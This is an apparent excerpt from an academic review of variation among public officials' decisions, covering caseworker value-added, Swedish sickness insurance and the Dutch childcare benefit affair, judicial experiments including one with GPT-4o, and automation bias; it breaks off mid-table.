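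Relying on managers' accounts of how their offices assign clients is riskier. In *How important are caseworkers*, Lagerström (2011) asked Swedish managers how they allocated clients and studied the 69 offices that reported a random method. Clients' age, gender and ethnic origin did not seem to differ systematically between caseworkers in these offices. But when Cederlöf and colleagues examined fuller records, they found strong sorting of clients between caseworkers at many of the same offices. Lagerström's estimates may therefore partly reflect differences between clients.

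### Separating skill from luck

A caseworker's value-added is the estimated difference that this caseworker makes to clients' outcomes, compared with colleagues who have similar cases. Economists developed the method to study teachers. In its simplest form, it divides a client's outcome into three parts:

outcome = average for the office that year + caseworker's value-added + everything particular to the client

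When cases are assigned by rota, chance differences between caseworkers' results average out over a very large number of clients, but few caseworkers have that many. About 63% of Swedish jobseekers left unemployment within 180 days. If all caseworkers were equally good and each had 100 clients, the share of clients leaving unemployment in that time would still vary between caseworkers by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points (√(0.63 × 0.37 / 100)).

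Researchers separate real differences between caseworkers from luck by estimating each caseworker's value-added separately for each year and calculating the covariance of the same caseworkers' estimates across years. Since only real differences should persist, this covariance estimates the variance of true value-added. In Sweden, the raw estimates for leaving unemployment within 180 days had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, but the standard deviation of the true differences was only 3.0 points. True differences therefore accounted for less than 4% of the variance in the raw estimates ((3.0 / 15.9)² = 0.036). Some of the noise came from correcting for exceptions to the rota, which makes the estimates less precise.

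Researchers can also use the true variance to correct an individual caseworker's score, a step called shrinkage:

corrected score = raw score × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of true value-added and E is the variance that chance adds to this caseworker's score. For example, a caseworker's clients might do 10 points better than the office average. If true value-added has a standard deviation of 3 points, V is 9. With 100 clients, E is about 23, and the best guess is that the caseworker is 2.8 points better than average. With 400 clients, E falls to about 6, and the best guess rises to roughly 6 points. The method usually assumes that a caseworker's value-added stays constant. If caseworkers improve or lose motivation, their results vary more from year to year, and the method understates how much caseworkers differ in any single year.

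### The size of the difference

The table shows how far apart caseworkers were before and after researchers corrected for chance. "Spread" means the standard deviation across caseworkers.

| Study | Outcome | Raw spread | Corrected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cederlöf and colleagues, Sweden | Left unemployment within 90 days | 17.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Cederlöf and colleagues, Sweden | Left unemployment within 180 days | 15.9 points | 3.0 points |
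| Ziegler, Austria | Days worked in the first year | 10.4 days | 5.9 days |
| Lagerström, Sweden | Employed after about a year | 11.3 points | 7.0 points |

Lagerström's figure is the largest and the least reliable, both because of the sorting of clients and because the caseworkers had only 12 clients each on average. By a rough calculation, chance alone would give their employment rates a spread of about 14 points (√(0.54 × 0.46 / 12)), more than the raw spread Lagerström reported, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining 7 points is real.

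Cederlöf and colleagues (*Journal of the European Economic Association*, December 2025) express the effect in standard deviations of the outcome so that they can compare it with other professions. A caseworker who is one standard deviation better raises job finding by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, whereas the usual estimate for teachers' effect on pupils' results is 0.10 to 0.30. This means that 30 more clients in every 1,000 leave unemployment within six months, and spells are about 11% shorter. The effect of one caseworker, who may see a client for less than an hour a month, is modest, but it adds up to a large effect across an agency with thousands of caseworkers.

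Clients can leave unemployment without finding work, as the German linked survey showed, and a caseworker might also hurry them into bad jobs. Ziegler's Austrian data cover both possibilities because they include social security records of employment and pay. Clients of a caseworker one standard deviation better than average worked about six more days in the first year, when the average was 179, and 12 more over two years. Caseworkers who got clients into work sooner also tended to get them into better-paid jobs (a correlation of 0.27). The caseworker made the most difference for foreign nationals, who worked about 23 more days if their caseworker was one standard deviation better.

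Schiprowski (2020), in *The Role of Caseworkers in Unemployment Insurance*, reached similar conclusions without a rota by studying Swiss caseworkers' unplanned absences. The paper counts caseworkers as absent when they held none of their scheduled meetings for several days in a row. Clients stayed unemployed 12 days (5%) longer for each meeting they lost to an absence, even though another caseworker stepped in about half the time.

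Schiprowski then ranked caseworkers within each office by their results with clients who had not been affected by an absence. Losing a meeting with a caseworker in the better half lengthened unemployment by 13%, while losing one with a caseworker in the weaker half made no difference. Meetings with weaker caseworkers may still have been useful, because clients who lost one had fewer meetings but often saw a better caseworker instead, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out. A meeting with a better caseworker led to about as many programme assignments as a meeting with anyone else, so the programmes they chose don't explain their success, and the records don't show what else they did differently.

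### What better caseworkers do

A caseworker's recorded background is a poor guide to how well their clients will do. Cederlöf and colleagues found no detectable effect of caseworkers' level or field of education, earlier private-sector jobs or own past unemployment. Cognitive and non-cognitive test scores did not predict success either, but the scores came from military enlistment tests and covered only men.

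Experience helped a little, but only over the first two years. Female officials' clients had spells 3.1% shorter than male officials' clients. Khaliliaraghi, Lundborg and Vikström (2026), in *Gender Gaps Under Comparable Tasks*, used data from the same service up to 2014 and also found that women did better, but considered the difference small.

Caseworkers' habits predicted results better than their backgrounds did. Cederlöf and colleagues called caseworkers "restrictive" if they sent an above-median share of clients to work practice, "supportive" if they sent an above-median share to training or intensive job-search help, and "active" if they held more meetings per month than the median caseworker. The table gives the estimated effect of each style on leaving unemployment, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

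| Caseworker's style | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | +3.1 (1.1) | +1.8 (1.1) |
| Supportive | +0.4 (1.0) | +0.7 (1.0) |
| Active | +2.6 (1.2) | +4.2 (1.1) |

Restrictive caseworkers did better than less restrictive ones, at least in the first three months. The evidence is weaker that a restrictive style works better than a supportive one, because the margins of error of the two estimates overlap. The result for active caseworkers may be partly an artefact. If meetings are most frequent at the start of a spell, a caseworker whose clients leave quickly will average more meetings per month even if the meetings achieve nothing. In the offices with the clearest rotas, the 180-day estimate for active caseworkers was also smaller, at 2.8 points.

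Like sanction rates, these styles describe officials' conduct, not the attitude behind it. Work practice in Sweden was a placement of three to six months with a public or private employer. The researchers classed it as restrictive because it takes up free time and tests whether someone is ready to take a job. Yet the optimistic caseworkers in Nielsen and Rosholm's Danish study also sent more clients to employers, so caseworkers may intend a placement as help as well as a test.

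In Austria, restrictive measures were associated with worse results. Clients worked 0.9 fewer days in the first year if their caseworker was one standard deviation more inclined to suspend benefits, and 3.3 fewer days if the caseworker was one standard deviation more inclined to use training. Caseworkers who passed on more vacancies got their clients about one extra day of work.

Ziegler warns against reading these as effects of the measures, and a calculation supports the warning. A caseworker one standard deviation more inclined to use training sends about two more clients in every 100 on a course. If the courses caused the whole difference, each extra participant would have lost about 170 days of work (3.3 / 0.019), almost as many as the average client worked all year, even though most courses lasted only a few weeks. The caseworkers who relied on training must have differed in other ways,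 or longer unemployment may lead to training, because it gives clients more time to end up on a course. The Swedish researchers reduced the second problem by adjusting for how long clients had been unemployed.

Many Danish job centres assign clients to caseworkers by day of birth, and some caseworkers send far more clients to classroom training than others do. A client's birthday therefore affects the chance of going on a course. *What Works for the Unemployed?* (Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, 2025) uses these differences between caseworkers as an instrument to estimate the effect of training. Among clients whose training depended on which caseworker they got, classroom training raised employment by 29% two years after they lost their jobs. A conventional comparison of participants with similar non-participants suggested that training did harm, because people with worse prospects were more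 likely to take it.

The Danish estimate depends on the assumption that caseworkers who favour training do not treat clients differently in other ways that matter. Humlum and colleagues found no connection between caseworkers' use of training and their experience, caseload or timing of meetings. They also found that having a caseworker who favoured training made no difference to clients whose training did not depend on the caseworker. These checks make the assumption plausible, though they cannot cover a caseworker's enthusiasm or tact.

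Timing may explain part of the difference between the Danish and Austrian results. People on a course have less time to look for work, and in Denmark most of the gain came after they had finished. Timing could also have affected the results of the Swedish sickness insurance study, which followed people for only nine months. If the benefits of rehabilitation take as long to appear as those of Danish training, caseworkers who believe in it would look less effective than they are. This is only a possibility, because programmes for sick employees differ from courses for unemployed people.

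### Disability benefits and prison sentences

An employment caseworker influences a client through many small choices. It is easier to see how many cases depend on who decides them when an official instead makes a single decision to grant or refuse. In the United States, Social Security Disability Insurance examiners apply one legal standard to people who say they are too ill or disabled to work. In the 2011 version of their paper, Maestas and colleagues argue that applicants with the same recorded characteristics reach examiners at random, so some get a more generous examiner by luck.

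Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, estimated that 23% of applicants were on the margin of entry to the programme, meaning that their outcome could depend on which examiner they got. If examiners rank claims the same way and differ only in how strict they are, this share equals the gap in approval rates between the most generous examiner and the strictest. The New Jersey judges of 1932 differed about as widely, with a gap of 24 percentage points in imprisonment rates between the most severe and the most lenient. Both figures compare extremes, so they don't show how much two typical officials differ.

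The decision also had a large effect on whether applicants worked. Among those on the margin, employment would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefit. Moving every applicant from the most generous examiner to the strictest would therefore raise employment among all applicants by about 6 points (0.23 × 28). Higher employment is not necessarily better for applicants, since some may have gone back to work in poor health because they had no other income.

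Examiners do little for applicants besides deciding their claims, so researchers can attribute the later difference to the decision more safely than they can with caseworkers. The design still does not show whether a strict examiner dreads paying people who could work, doubts certain diagnoses or is slower to ask a doctor for missing evidence.

### How much of the difference could be attitude

Value-added includes everything that distinguishes one official from colleagues in the same office, such as skill, effort, contacts with employers and manner, as well as attitudes. It therefore limits how well any attitude can predict clients' outcomes. Let σ be the standard deviation of value-added and *r* the correlation between an attitude and value-added. Clients whose caseworker is one standard deviation higher on the attitude then differ, on average, by

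r × σ

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, the difference cannot exceed σ. In the Swedish employment service, the difference in the share of people leaving unemployment within 90 days would therefore be at most 2.6 points, even if a single attitude explained all the variation between officials.

The sickness insurance study gives a rough idea of how far below the limit a real attitude may lie. One standard deviation on the rules index was 0.21, which corresponds to a difference of 0.63 points in returns to work at three months (0.21 × 3.0). If sickness insurance caseworkers differ as much as employment caseworkers do, *r* is 0.63 / 2.6, or about 0.24. Attitudes toward rules would then account for about 6% of the variance in value-added (0.24²). The two agencies do different work, and a three-question index is an imprecise measure, so the true share could well be higher. But the measurement error would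 have to be very large for this attitude to be the main reason caseworkers differ.

The limit applies to prediction, and changing an attitude could have a larger effect. Suppose strictness speeds up clients' return to work by 3 points, but strict caseworkers also tend to hold fewer meetings, which slows it by 2 points. The strict caseworkers' value-added would be only 1 point higher than their colleagues'. If the agency persuaded a lenient caseworker to be stricter without holding fewer meetings, that caseworker's clients would gain the full 3 points.

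Averages can also hide an effect, because a caseworker who speeds up some clients and holds back others may have a value-added of zero. Cederlöf and colleagues found a mild version of this. Clients did slightly better when they and their caseworker both came from the private sector or both came from outside it, so the same caseworker was a better choice for some clients than for others.

Attitudes that all colleagues share do not show up in value-added estimates, because the method compares each caseworker with the average for the same office and year. Suppose all ten caseworkers in an office come to regard eligibility checks as pointless and stop doing them, and their clients stay on benefit a month longer as a result. No caseworker's clients do worse than the others', so the estimated effect of each caseworker is zero. To detect the extra month, researchers would have to compare the office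 with other offices, or with itself before the caseworkers changed their minds.

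## When a whole agency changes how it applies the rules

The agencies that ran sickness insurance in Sweden and childcare benefit in the Netherlands both had years when practice changed throughout the agency while the law stayed much the same. These cases give an idea of how much an attitude shared by all officials in an agency can affect decisions.

### Swedish sickness insurance after 2015

*Shifting to Value-Based Principles in Sickness Insurance* (Ståhl and Andersson, 2018) is based on interviews in 2013 with 57 officials and managers at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan). The officials described their role as gentler and broader than before, with more attention to the client's whole situation. Managers had introduced the new approach to win back public trust after a period of strict assessment, not because the rules had changed. For several years caseworkers also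 did fewer of the checks at the time limits, according to the agency's report *Vad händer efter avslutad sjukpenning?* (2018).

The direction reversed in 2015, when the government set a target for the average number of sick days. *Managing moral distress* (Altermark, 2025) describes the target as a 10% cut. In a separate memo, the government told the agency to reach the target by interpreting the existing law more strictly, especially for people with long absences. The agency also received more resources to test people's work capacity at the time limits, according to the government inquiry *Samspel för hälsa* (SOU, 2018).

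*Välfärdsstatens tjänare eller herre?*, a study of the agency's own ideology, describes a system that grew more restrictive without a corresponding change in the law. The main amendment of these years even favoured claimants by abolishing Sweden's 914-day limit on sickness benefit in 2016.

The agency's instructions did change. Caseworkers had previously combined the medical certificate with detailed knowledge of the claimant. Under guidelines issued in 2016, their main task became checking whether the certificate contained the required information. They held far fewer meetings with claimants, and in-house specialists passed on managers' demands for stricter assessment. Caseworkers also began to share cases in teams, which *Commitment and control*, an ethnography of the agency, describes as "moral corsets" on their members.

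Altermark interviewed 14 caseworkers about the change. Around half tried to keep their feelings about claimants apart from their work. "I am not hired to be a fellow human," one said. The others could not accept the new practice, and one recalled managers complaining that there were too few refusals. All of these critics had resigned or were on leave, and almost all had joined before 2015. Altermark recruited through online advertisements, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to come forward, and the even split is weak evidence about the workforce. But the interviews do show that the change led some caseworkers to refuse people they still believed were too ill to work.

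Altermark reports that refusals after day 180 rose fivefold. The agency's figures show a smaller increase in the share of people refused at that stage, from 7% in 2014 to 12–14% in 2015 and 2016. The share of all insured people whose claims the agency refused rose almost fivefold, from 1.2% in 2014 to 5.8% in 2017. The sources cover different years and people, and the number of refusals after day 180 can grow faster than the share refused if more people reach that day.

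Some of the increase came from checking more people rather than judging them more harshly. Work was the main source of income a year later for 62% of those refused in 2014 and 70% of those refused in 2015. This share should have fallen if caseworkers had simply begun refusing sicker people. However, a better labour market could also explain why it rose, and the figures end before the 2016 guidelines could have had much effect.

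The agency said it was correcting earlier leniency. In Flamman's *Fler avslag för sjukskrivna*, an official explained that the agency's legal department thought some people might have been paid for far too long. In its annual report for 2018, Försäkringskassan said that part of its job was to refuse claims that do not meet the conditions. Altermark argues that the new practice went beyond the law. Several caseworkers believed that after day 180 a claimant had to be unable to do any job at all to qualify, but Altermark shows that this was wrong, citing the legislation and a 2018 ruling by the Supreme Administrative Court.

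Courts changed only about 15% of the decisions they reviewed, according to Försäkringskassan's *Svar på regeringsuppdrag* (2020). This is limited evidence that the agency applied the rules correctly, because many people never appeal, and a court that shares the agency's reading will uphold it even if a later court would not.

It is also unclear how much the refusals harmed people. Among people who stopped claiming in 2015 without a refusal, 85% had work as their main income a year later, compared with 70% of those refused. Only 1.3% of the refused had neither earnings nor social insurance income. In the poorest quarter, however, annual earnings fell from about 150,000 kronor before the illness to about 25,000 two years after the refusal, and benefits made up only part of the loss.

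These comparisons do not isolate the effect of refusal, because the people who were refused may already have been sicker or less employable. Sweden's National Audit Office provided better evidence by studying just over 5,000 people who had asked the agency to reconsider a refusal between 2009 and 2012. It concluded that refusal reduced later sick leave and raised earnings, and found no evidence of an effect on health. But those refusals came before the stricter practice, and Altermark's earlier research documented people whose health deteriorated after they were refused during the stricter period.

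### A fivefold rise and a difference of 3.5 days

The fivefold rise in refusals could be an effect of the same size as the 3.5-day difference in average sick leave between the caseworkers who thought best and worst of the rules in the 2010–2011 case data. The rise sounds far larger because it is the relative growth of an uncommon decision. An increase from 1.2% to 5.8% means 46 more refusals per 1,000 people. If each of these shortened an absence by 76 days (an invented figure), the average would fall by 3.5 days (46 × 76 / 1,000).

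In *Svar på ISF-rapport* (2023), Försäkringskassan estimated how many people would have been on sick leave if its refusal rate had stayed at the 2015 level. The number of ongoing cases fell by just over 7%, and the higher refusal rate explained just under 2 percentage points of that. This is similar to the 3% difference in days between the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of caseworkers.

The estimate probably leaves out part of the effect because it covers only refusals. Some people may have returned to work or given up their claims because they expected a refusal, as happened when Sweden introduced the deadlines in 2008. The agency also had an interest in a low figure, since it was replying to criticism from the Social Insurance Inspectorate (ISF) that its practice had followed political pressure. The agency called this a serious accusation, because Swedish authorities must disregard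 government instructions on how to apply the law, but it admitted that its legal guidance had been unstable.

The comparisons would measure different things even if they used the same unit. The linked survey compared colleagues who had the same managers and instructions. After 2015, the guidelines, managers, targets and staff changed, as did the economy and people's illnesses. Together, these changes could affect decisions more than a caseworker's own attitude would, and they could do so even if no caseworker's attitude changed.

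The change in practice eventually affected the law. According to ISF, the consequences of the increase in refusals from 2016 led to most of the rule changes in 2021 and 2022.

### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

For years, Dutch courts shared the officials' strict reading of the childcare benefit rules. The benefit covers part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. Under a 2005 act on income-related benefits, a parent who has received too much owes the amount to be recovered "in its entirety". The tax authority combined this clause with an all-or-nothing test of entitlement, under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the right to any benefit for that year.

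Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and the parent owes the other €2,000, but can prove paying only €1,500. On the strict reading, the parent must repay the whole €10,000. If the agency instead reduces the benefit in proportion to the costs actually paid, the parent keeps €9,583 (10,000 × 11,500 / 12,000) and repays €417.

The Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for such disputes, long upheld the strict reading, under which the act left officials no room to consider whether a demand was proportionate. On 23 October 2019 it abandoned this position and ruled that the tax authority could base the benefit on the costs parents had paid, and could recover less than the full amount in special circumstances. Officials gained this discretion even though Parliament had not changed the clause.

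The strict reading had support well beyond the tax authority. Politicians demanded tough action after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, and lower courts generally followed the Council of State. In *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, parliament and judges. The Council of State's judicial division later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Some officials objected. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate parents in one group of cases, but it did not. Officials who disagreed could do little while their superiors and the highest court both accepted the strict reading.

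The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered. Nearly 70,000 had asked to be recognized as victims by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the authorities have since accepted more than 30,000 of them. Many parents fell deep into debt. The strict reading caused only part of this harm, because officials also stopped benefits on weak suspicions of fraud and ignored evidence that parents sent in.

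From 2013 the tax authority used a model to estimate the risk that a parent's application was incorrect, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that reviewers received no explanation of a high score. The model did not determine how much a parent had to repay, and many parents came under suspicion without being flagged by it, when a fraud team investigated their childminding agency. A fairer model would have changed which parents officials investigated, but under the strict reading a parent with a small shortfall would still have faced a demand for the whole benefit. The affair has since become a standard example in debates about legal duties to have humans review decisions.

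### Telling caseworkers what works

Both histories involve many changes at once. An experiment in Amsterdam shows more clearly how caseworkers respond to instructions and to evidence. *Caseworker's discretion and the effectiveness of welfare-to-work programs* (Bolhaar, Ketel and van der Klaauw, 2020) covers people who began claiming welfare between April 2012 and March 2013 and whom the city expected to find work within six months.

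Caseworkers could offer three kinds of help. The first was counselling, which consisted of regular meetings about the job search. The second was direct matching, in which the caseworker put the client forward for a particular vacancy, often with a wage subsidy or an unpaid trial period. The third was an eight-week job-search course with daily sessions.

Bolhaar and colleagues randomly assigned caseworkers to one of five regimes and changed the assignment every three months. Under three regimes, caseworkers had to use one of the programmes as much as possible. Under the fourth they had to offer no help, and under the fifth they could choose. Caseworkers could depart from a regime if it did not suit a client. Each new client went to whichever caseworker in the local office had the fewest cases, which the researchers treated as random. They excluded one of the five offices because an interim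 manager had told staff there to ignore the experiment, which left 1,679 periods on welfare.

Instructions strongly affected what caseworkers did. They counselled 70% of clients when told to use counselling, compared with 10% when told to offer nothing. The corresponding shares were 50% and 10% for direct matching, and 36% and 3% for the course.

The table compares each regime with offering no help. Standard errors are in brackets.

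| Regime | Weeks on welfare, first year | Earnings, first year | Weeks on welfare, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | −1.0 (1.5) | −€633 (683) | −9.0 (4.4) |
| Job-search course | −0.2 (1.5) | −€1,793 (654) | −2.1 (4.4) |
| Direct matching | −2.3 (1.5) | +€262 (693) | −11.0 (4.4) |
| Caseworker's choice | −1.8 (1.4) | −€240 (655) | −8.9 (4.3) |

The clearest result in the first year is that the course reduced earnings. The researchers suggest it steered people toward temporary agency jobs that did not suit them. Direct matching looks best overall, but its advantage over the caseworkers' own choices is well within the margin of error. If caseworkers had been good at choosing the right programme for each client, their choices should have produced better results than any single programme.

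When caseworkers were free to choose, some used direct matching for most of their clients and others almost never did. The 51 caseworkers had 394 clients under this regime, an average of fewer than eight each, so chance alone would give these rates a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points (√(0.36 × 0.64 / 7.7)). But caseworkers also disagreed about what to offer the same seven fictional clients, so chance did not explain all the differences. Caseworkers who often used a programme got no better results from it than those who rarely did.

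The researchers presented preliminary results at every office in April and May 2013 and surveyed the caseworkers that October. The table shows how 36 caseworkers said their views and practice had changed since before the experiment.

| Programme | Thought it more useful | Thought it less useful | Used it more | Used it less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 47% | 19% | 56% | 11% |
| Job-search course | 29% | 34% | 31% | 23% |
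| Direct matching | 46% | 43% | 34% | 31% |

Bolhaar and colleagues conclude that learning which programmes worked did not lead caseworkers to focus on them. The caseworkers' answers support this for direct matching, where nearly equal numbers reported using it more and using it less. But the researchers had no records of the programmes caseworkers chose after the experiment, so the conclusion relies on self-reports from 36 people.

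The caseworkers may also have had better reasons for their views than the article suggests. The researchers treat counselling as no better than offering nothing, yet over three years clients in the counselling regime spent nine fewer weeks on welfare. They did not work more, so the benefit to them is doubtful, but an agency that wants to reduce welfare spending could reasonably count the shorter time on welfare as a success. Some caseworkers also disliked direct matching because it gave employers free labour while asking little commitment from them, and evidence that matching shortens time on welfare does not answer that objection.

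### Training probation officers

Trials with probation officers tested more intensive training. In *An Experimental Demonstration of Training Probation Officers in Evidence-Based Community Supervision* (2011), Bonta, Bourgon and colleagues randomly assigned 80 Canadian officers to a training programme called STICS or to their usual work. The programme taught officers to spend less time on the conditions of probation and more on the attitudes that lead clients to offend. After a short course, officers met regularly to practise and received feedback on their work.

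Recordings of their meetings with clients showed that trained officers discussed these attitudes more and made more use of cognitive techniques, such as helping clients notice and change the thoughts that precede an offence. About 25% of their clients reoffended within two years, compared with about 40% of the other officers' clients.

The evidence on reoffending is weaker than the gap suggests. The study covered only 143 clients. Even if they had been evenly divided between the groups, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is only borderline statistically significant. Only 52 of the 80 officers supplied recordings, and the trained officers who did so may have been the most committed.

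Later studies had similar results. In a similar trial with American federal probation officers, known as STARR, trained officers used more of the skills they had learned, and their clients did somewhat better. Chadwick, Dewolf and Serin (2015) pooled ten studies of such training and found less reoffending among trained officers' clients, although not all of the studies assigned officers at random. The evidence that training changes how officers conduct meetings is stronger than the evidence that it reduces reoffending, because researchers could observe the change directly in recordings. Months of practice and feedback may change how officials work when a presentation of results, like the one in Amsterdam, does not.

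## Experiments in which everyone decides the same case

Rotas make caseloads equal only on average, and when a whole agency changes its practice, much else changes too. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing a case themselves and giving every official the same file, rule and information. Any difference in the decisions must then come from the officials or from chance. The researchers can also change one detail for a randomly chosen half of the officials and see whether this affects their decisions.

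Comparing officials who read different versions of a file answers a different question from comparing officials who read the same version. Suppose 100 officials read a file about a late application, and for half of them the file mentions that the applicant is a single parent. With the note, 60% accept the application, and without it 40% do. The 20-point gap is the effect of the note. It does not show that officials have different attitudes, because they might all feel the same extra sympathy for single parents. The evidence that officials differ is the 60–40 split among those who read the same version. Part of that split may be chance, since an official might decide differently on another day. Separating lasting differences from passing ones requires each official to decide several cases.

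Researchers get this control by using invented cases, so the officials' decisions have no real consequences. It is hard to tell which way this skews the results, because officials may take less care than they do at work, or they may follow the rules more closely because they know researchers are watching. They also decide without the targets, colleagues and appeals that constrain them in the office.

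### Judges, the law and sympathy

Judges are a hard test of whether personal leanings affect decisions, because their oaths require them to set aside their feelings about the parties, as Rachlinski notes in *Heart Versus Head* (2015). In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (2017), Rachlinski and Wistrich reviewed experiments and field studies and found that judges rule more favourably toward more sympathetic litigants.

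Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, compared the influence of sympathy with that of the law. They gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood point of law. They randomly varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's ruling and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant.

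The share of judges who upheld the lower court differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. With about 16 judges per defendant, the standard error of the difference is roughly 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from 14 to 76 points. The finding about precedent is much less certain, because the precedent would have had to change about 35 in every 100 decisions to stand out clearly from chance. The precedent was also weak, so a good judge might reasonably have given it little weight.

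In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's character. Weber expected officials to give reasons of this kind, but anyone who read them would have missed the influence of the defendant's character on the decisions. The judges may have hidden that influence or failed to notice it. Either way, a supervisor who checks only whether each decision has a respectable justification is unlikely to find it.

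Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, found no such effect of sympathy in a more ordinary case. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim for damages after a car accident. The judges had to choose which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann had some apply a rule, *lex loci delicti*, which selects the law of the place of the accident, and others a looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. They also varied where the accident happened, where the parties lived, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

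Suppose two people from a state without a limit on damages collide in a state that has one. Under the rule, the limit applies, while the standard allows a judge to argue that the home state has more to do with the dispute and award the full amount. If written law controls decisions, the place of the accident should strongly affect judges' decisions under the rule and affect them less predictably under the standard.

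Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law mattered or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Their earlier draft (2021) described the evidence on rules and standards as stronger. The study is too small to settle whether the rule constrained judges more. If each judge made a yes-or-no choice, the law's effect would have to be about 50 percentage points larger under the rule than under the standard for the difference to be clearly more than chance.

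In a summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) added that judges told to apply the standard tended to follow the old rule, so both groups often reached the result the rule required. They may have found it easier to apply the law of the place of the accident, or thought it the natural answer. Decisions were also less predictable than the researchers had expected, even when the rule seemed clear. This unpredictability bears more directly on differences between officials than the effect of sympathy does, because it concerns judges who had the same law and facts.

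An experiment with 61 judges would almost certainly have detected a sympathy effect of 45 points, but it could easily have missed one of 15. Differences between the cases might explain the contrast in results. A war crimes defendant's character may provoke stronger feelings than a driver's, and judges could defensibly rule either way on the question that decided the appeal. Sympathy may therefore matter a great deal in some cases and very little in others, and two small experiments cannot show which kind is more common.

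The judges in the accident case leaned toward plaintiffs, regardless of which party was more sympathetic. In the 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. These judges may have bent the rule to help the plaintiff, misread the law, or thought the cap did not apply. The experiment did not measure personal traits that could distinguish these explanations. DeHart-Davis linked rule-bending to nonconformity, but did not give the city employees a common case to decide.

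### A language model as the judge

Spamann and Klöhn also gave the war crimes appeal to law students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), they compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools and found opposite patterns in their decisions. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same task to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and found that it behaved like the students.

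| Who decided the appeal | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| Law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran reworded the instructions several ways to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They called the model a formalist judge, meaning one who applies legal rules and leaves other considerations aside. On this one case, the model came closer to Weber's impersonal official than experienced human officials did.

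Whether following the precedent makes the model a better judge depends on why the human judges departed from it. If they were reacting to the defendant's likeability, a decision-maker that ignores likeability treats people more equally. If experience had taught them when a weak precedent deserves little weight, the students and the model followed the precedent too readily. Both could be true, since the judges' indifference to precedent and their response to the defendant are separate results. Posner and Saran (2025) say in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judgment instead of reproducing it. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner later argued in a lecture that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

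A model that follows precedent in one appeal may still be inconsistent. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes tests in which language models judged how an ordinary speaker would apply a legal text to the facts of a dispute. Changing the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. If an agency let officials word the question themselves, they could therefore reach different decisions on identical cases even with the same model, so the procedure would have to fix the wording too.

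GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models may differ in how closely they follow precedent and how sensitive they are to wording. The tests of other models' sensitivity to wording also concerned the meaning of legal language, whereas the appeal came with full briefs setting out each side's arguments.

### Following advice and doubting it

Officials increasingly use an algorithm's recommendation when they decide, and researchers worry about two kinds of mistake. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, whatever it is, even when other available evidence contradicts it, as pilots and medical staff have done. Selective adherence means following a recommendation mainly when it fits what one already believed, so an official would correct some faulty recommendations but accept those that match their own prejudices.

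Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether street-level decision makers trust machines too readily, a tendency called automation bias. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes their work as a first experimental test of this bias among such decision makers. In an initial study, 605 people in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If participants had automation bias, they should have followed the algorithm more than the expert, but they did not.

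In a second study, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The experiment varied the teacher's background but not the participants' beliefs, so the researchers inferred the influence of prejudice from the pattern across participants.

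A third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, and this time it found no selective adherence either. The study took place shortly after the childcare benefit affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also have been more careful than the general public before the affair. The contrast between judges and law students is a reason to give more weight to results from actual officials.

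### Police officers and escape routes

Selten and colleagues tested whether professional experience has a similar influence. They had 124 Dutch police officers read up to three short descriptions of crimes: a burglary, the robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each case, the officer had to choose between two places to go to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the police were developing, recommended one of them.

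The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place would seem right to someone with experience. For instance, people who rob cash machines usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so officers would expect to go to the place near the motorway. The system randomly recommended either the expected place or the other one, with or without a reason. Officers then rated how much they trusted the recommendation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table gives the average ratings for the 294 completed descriptions.

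| Recommendation | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
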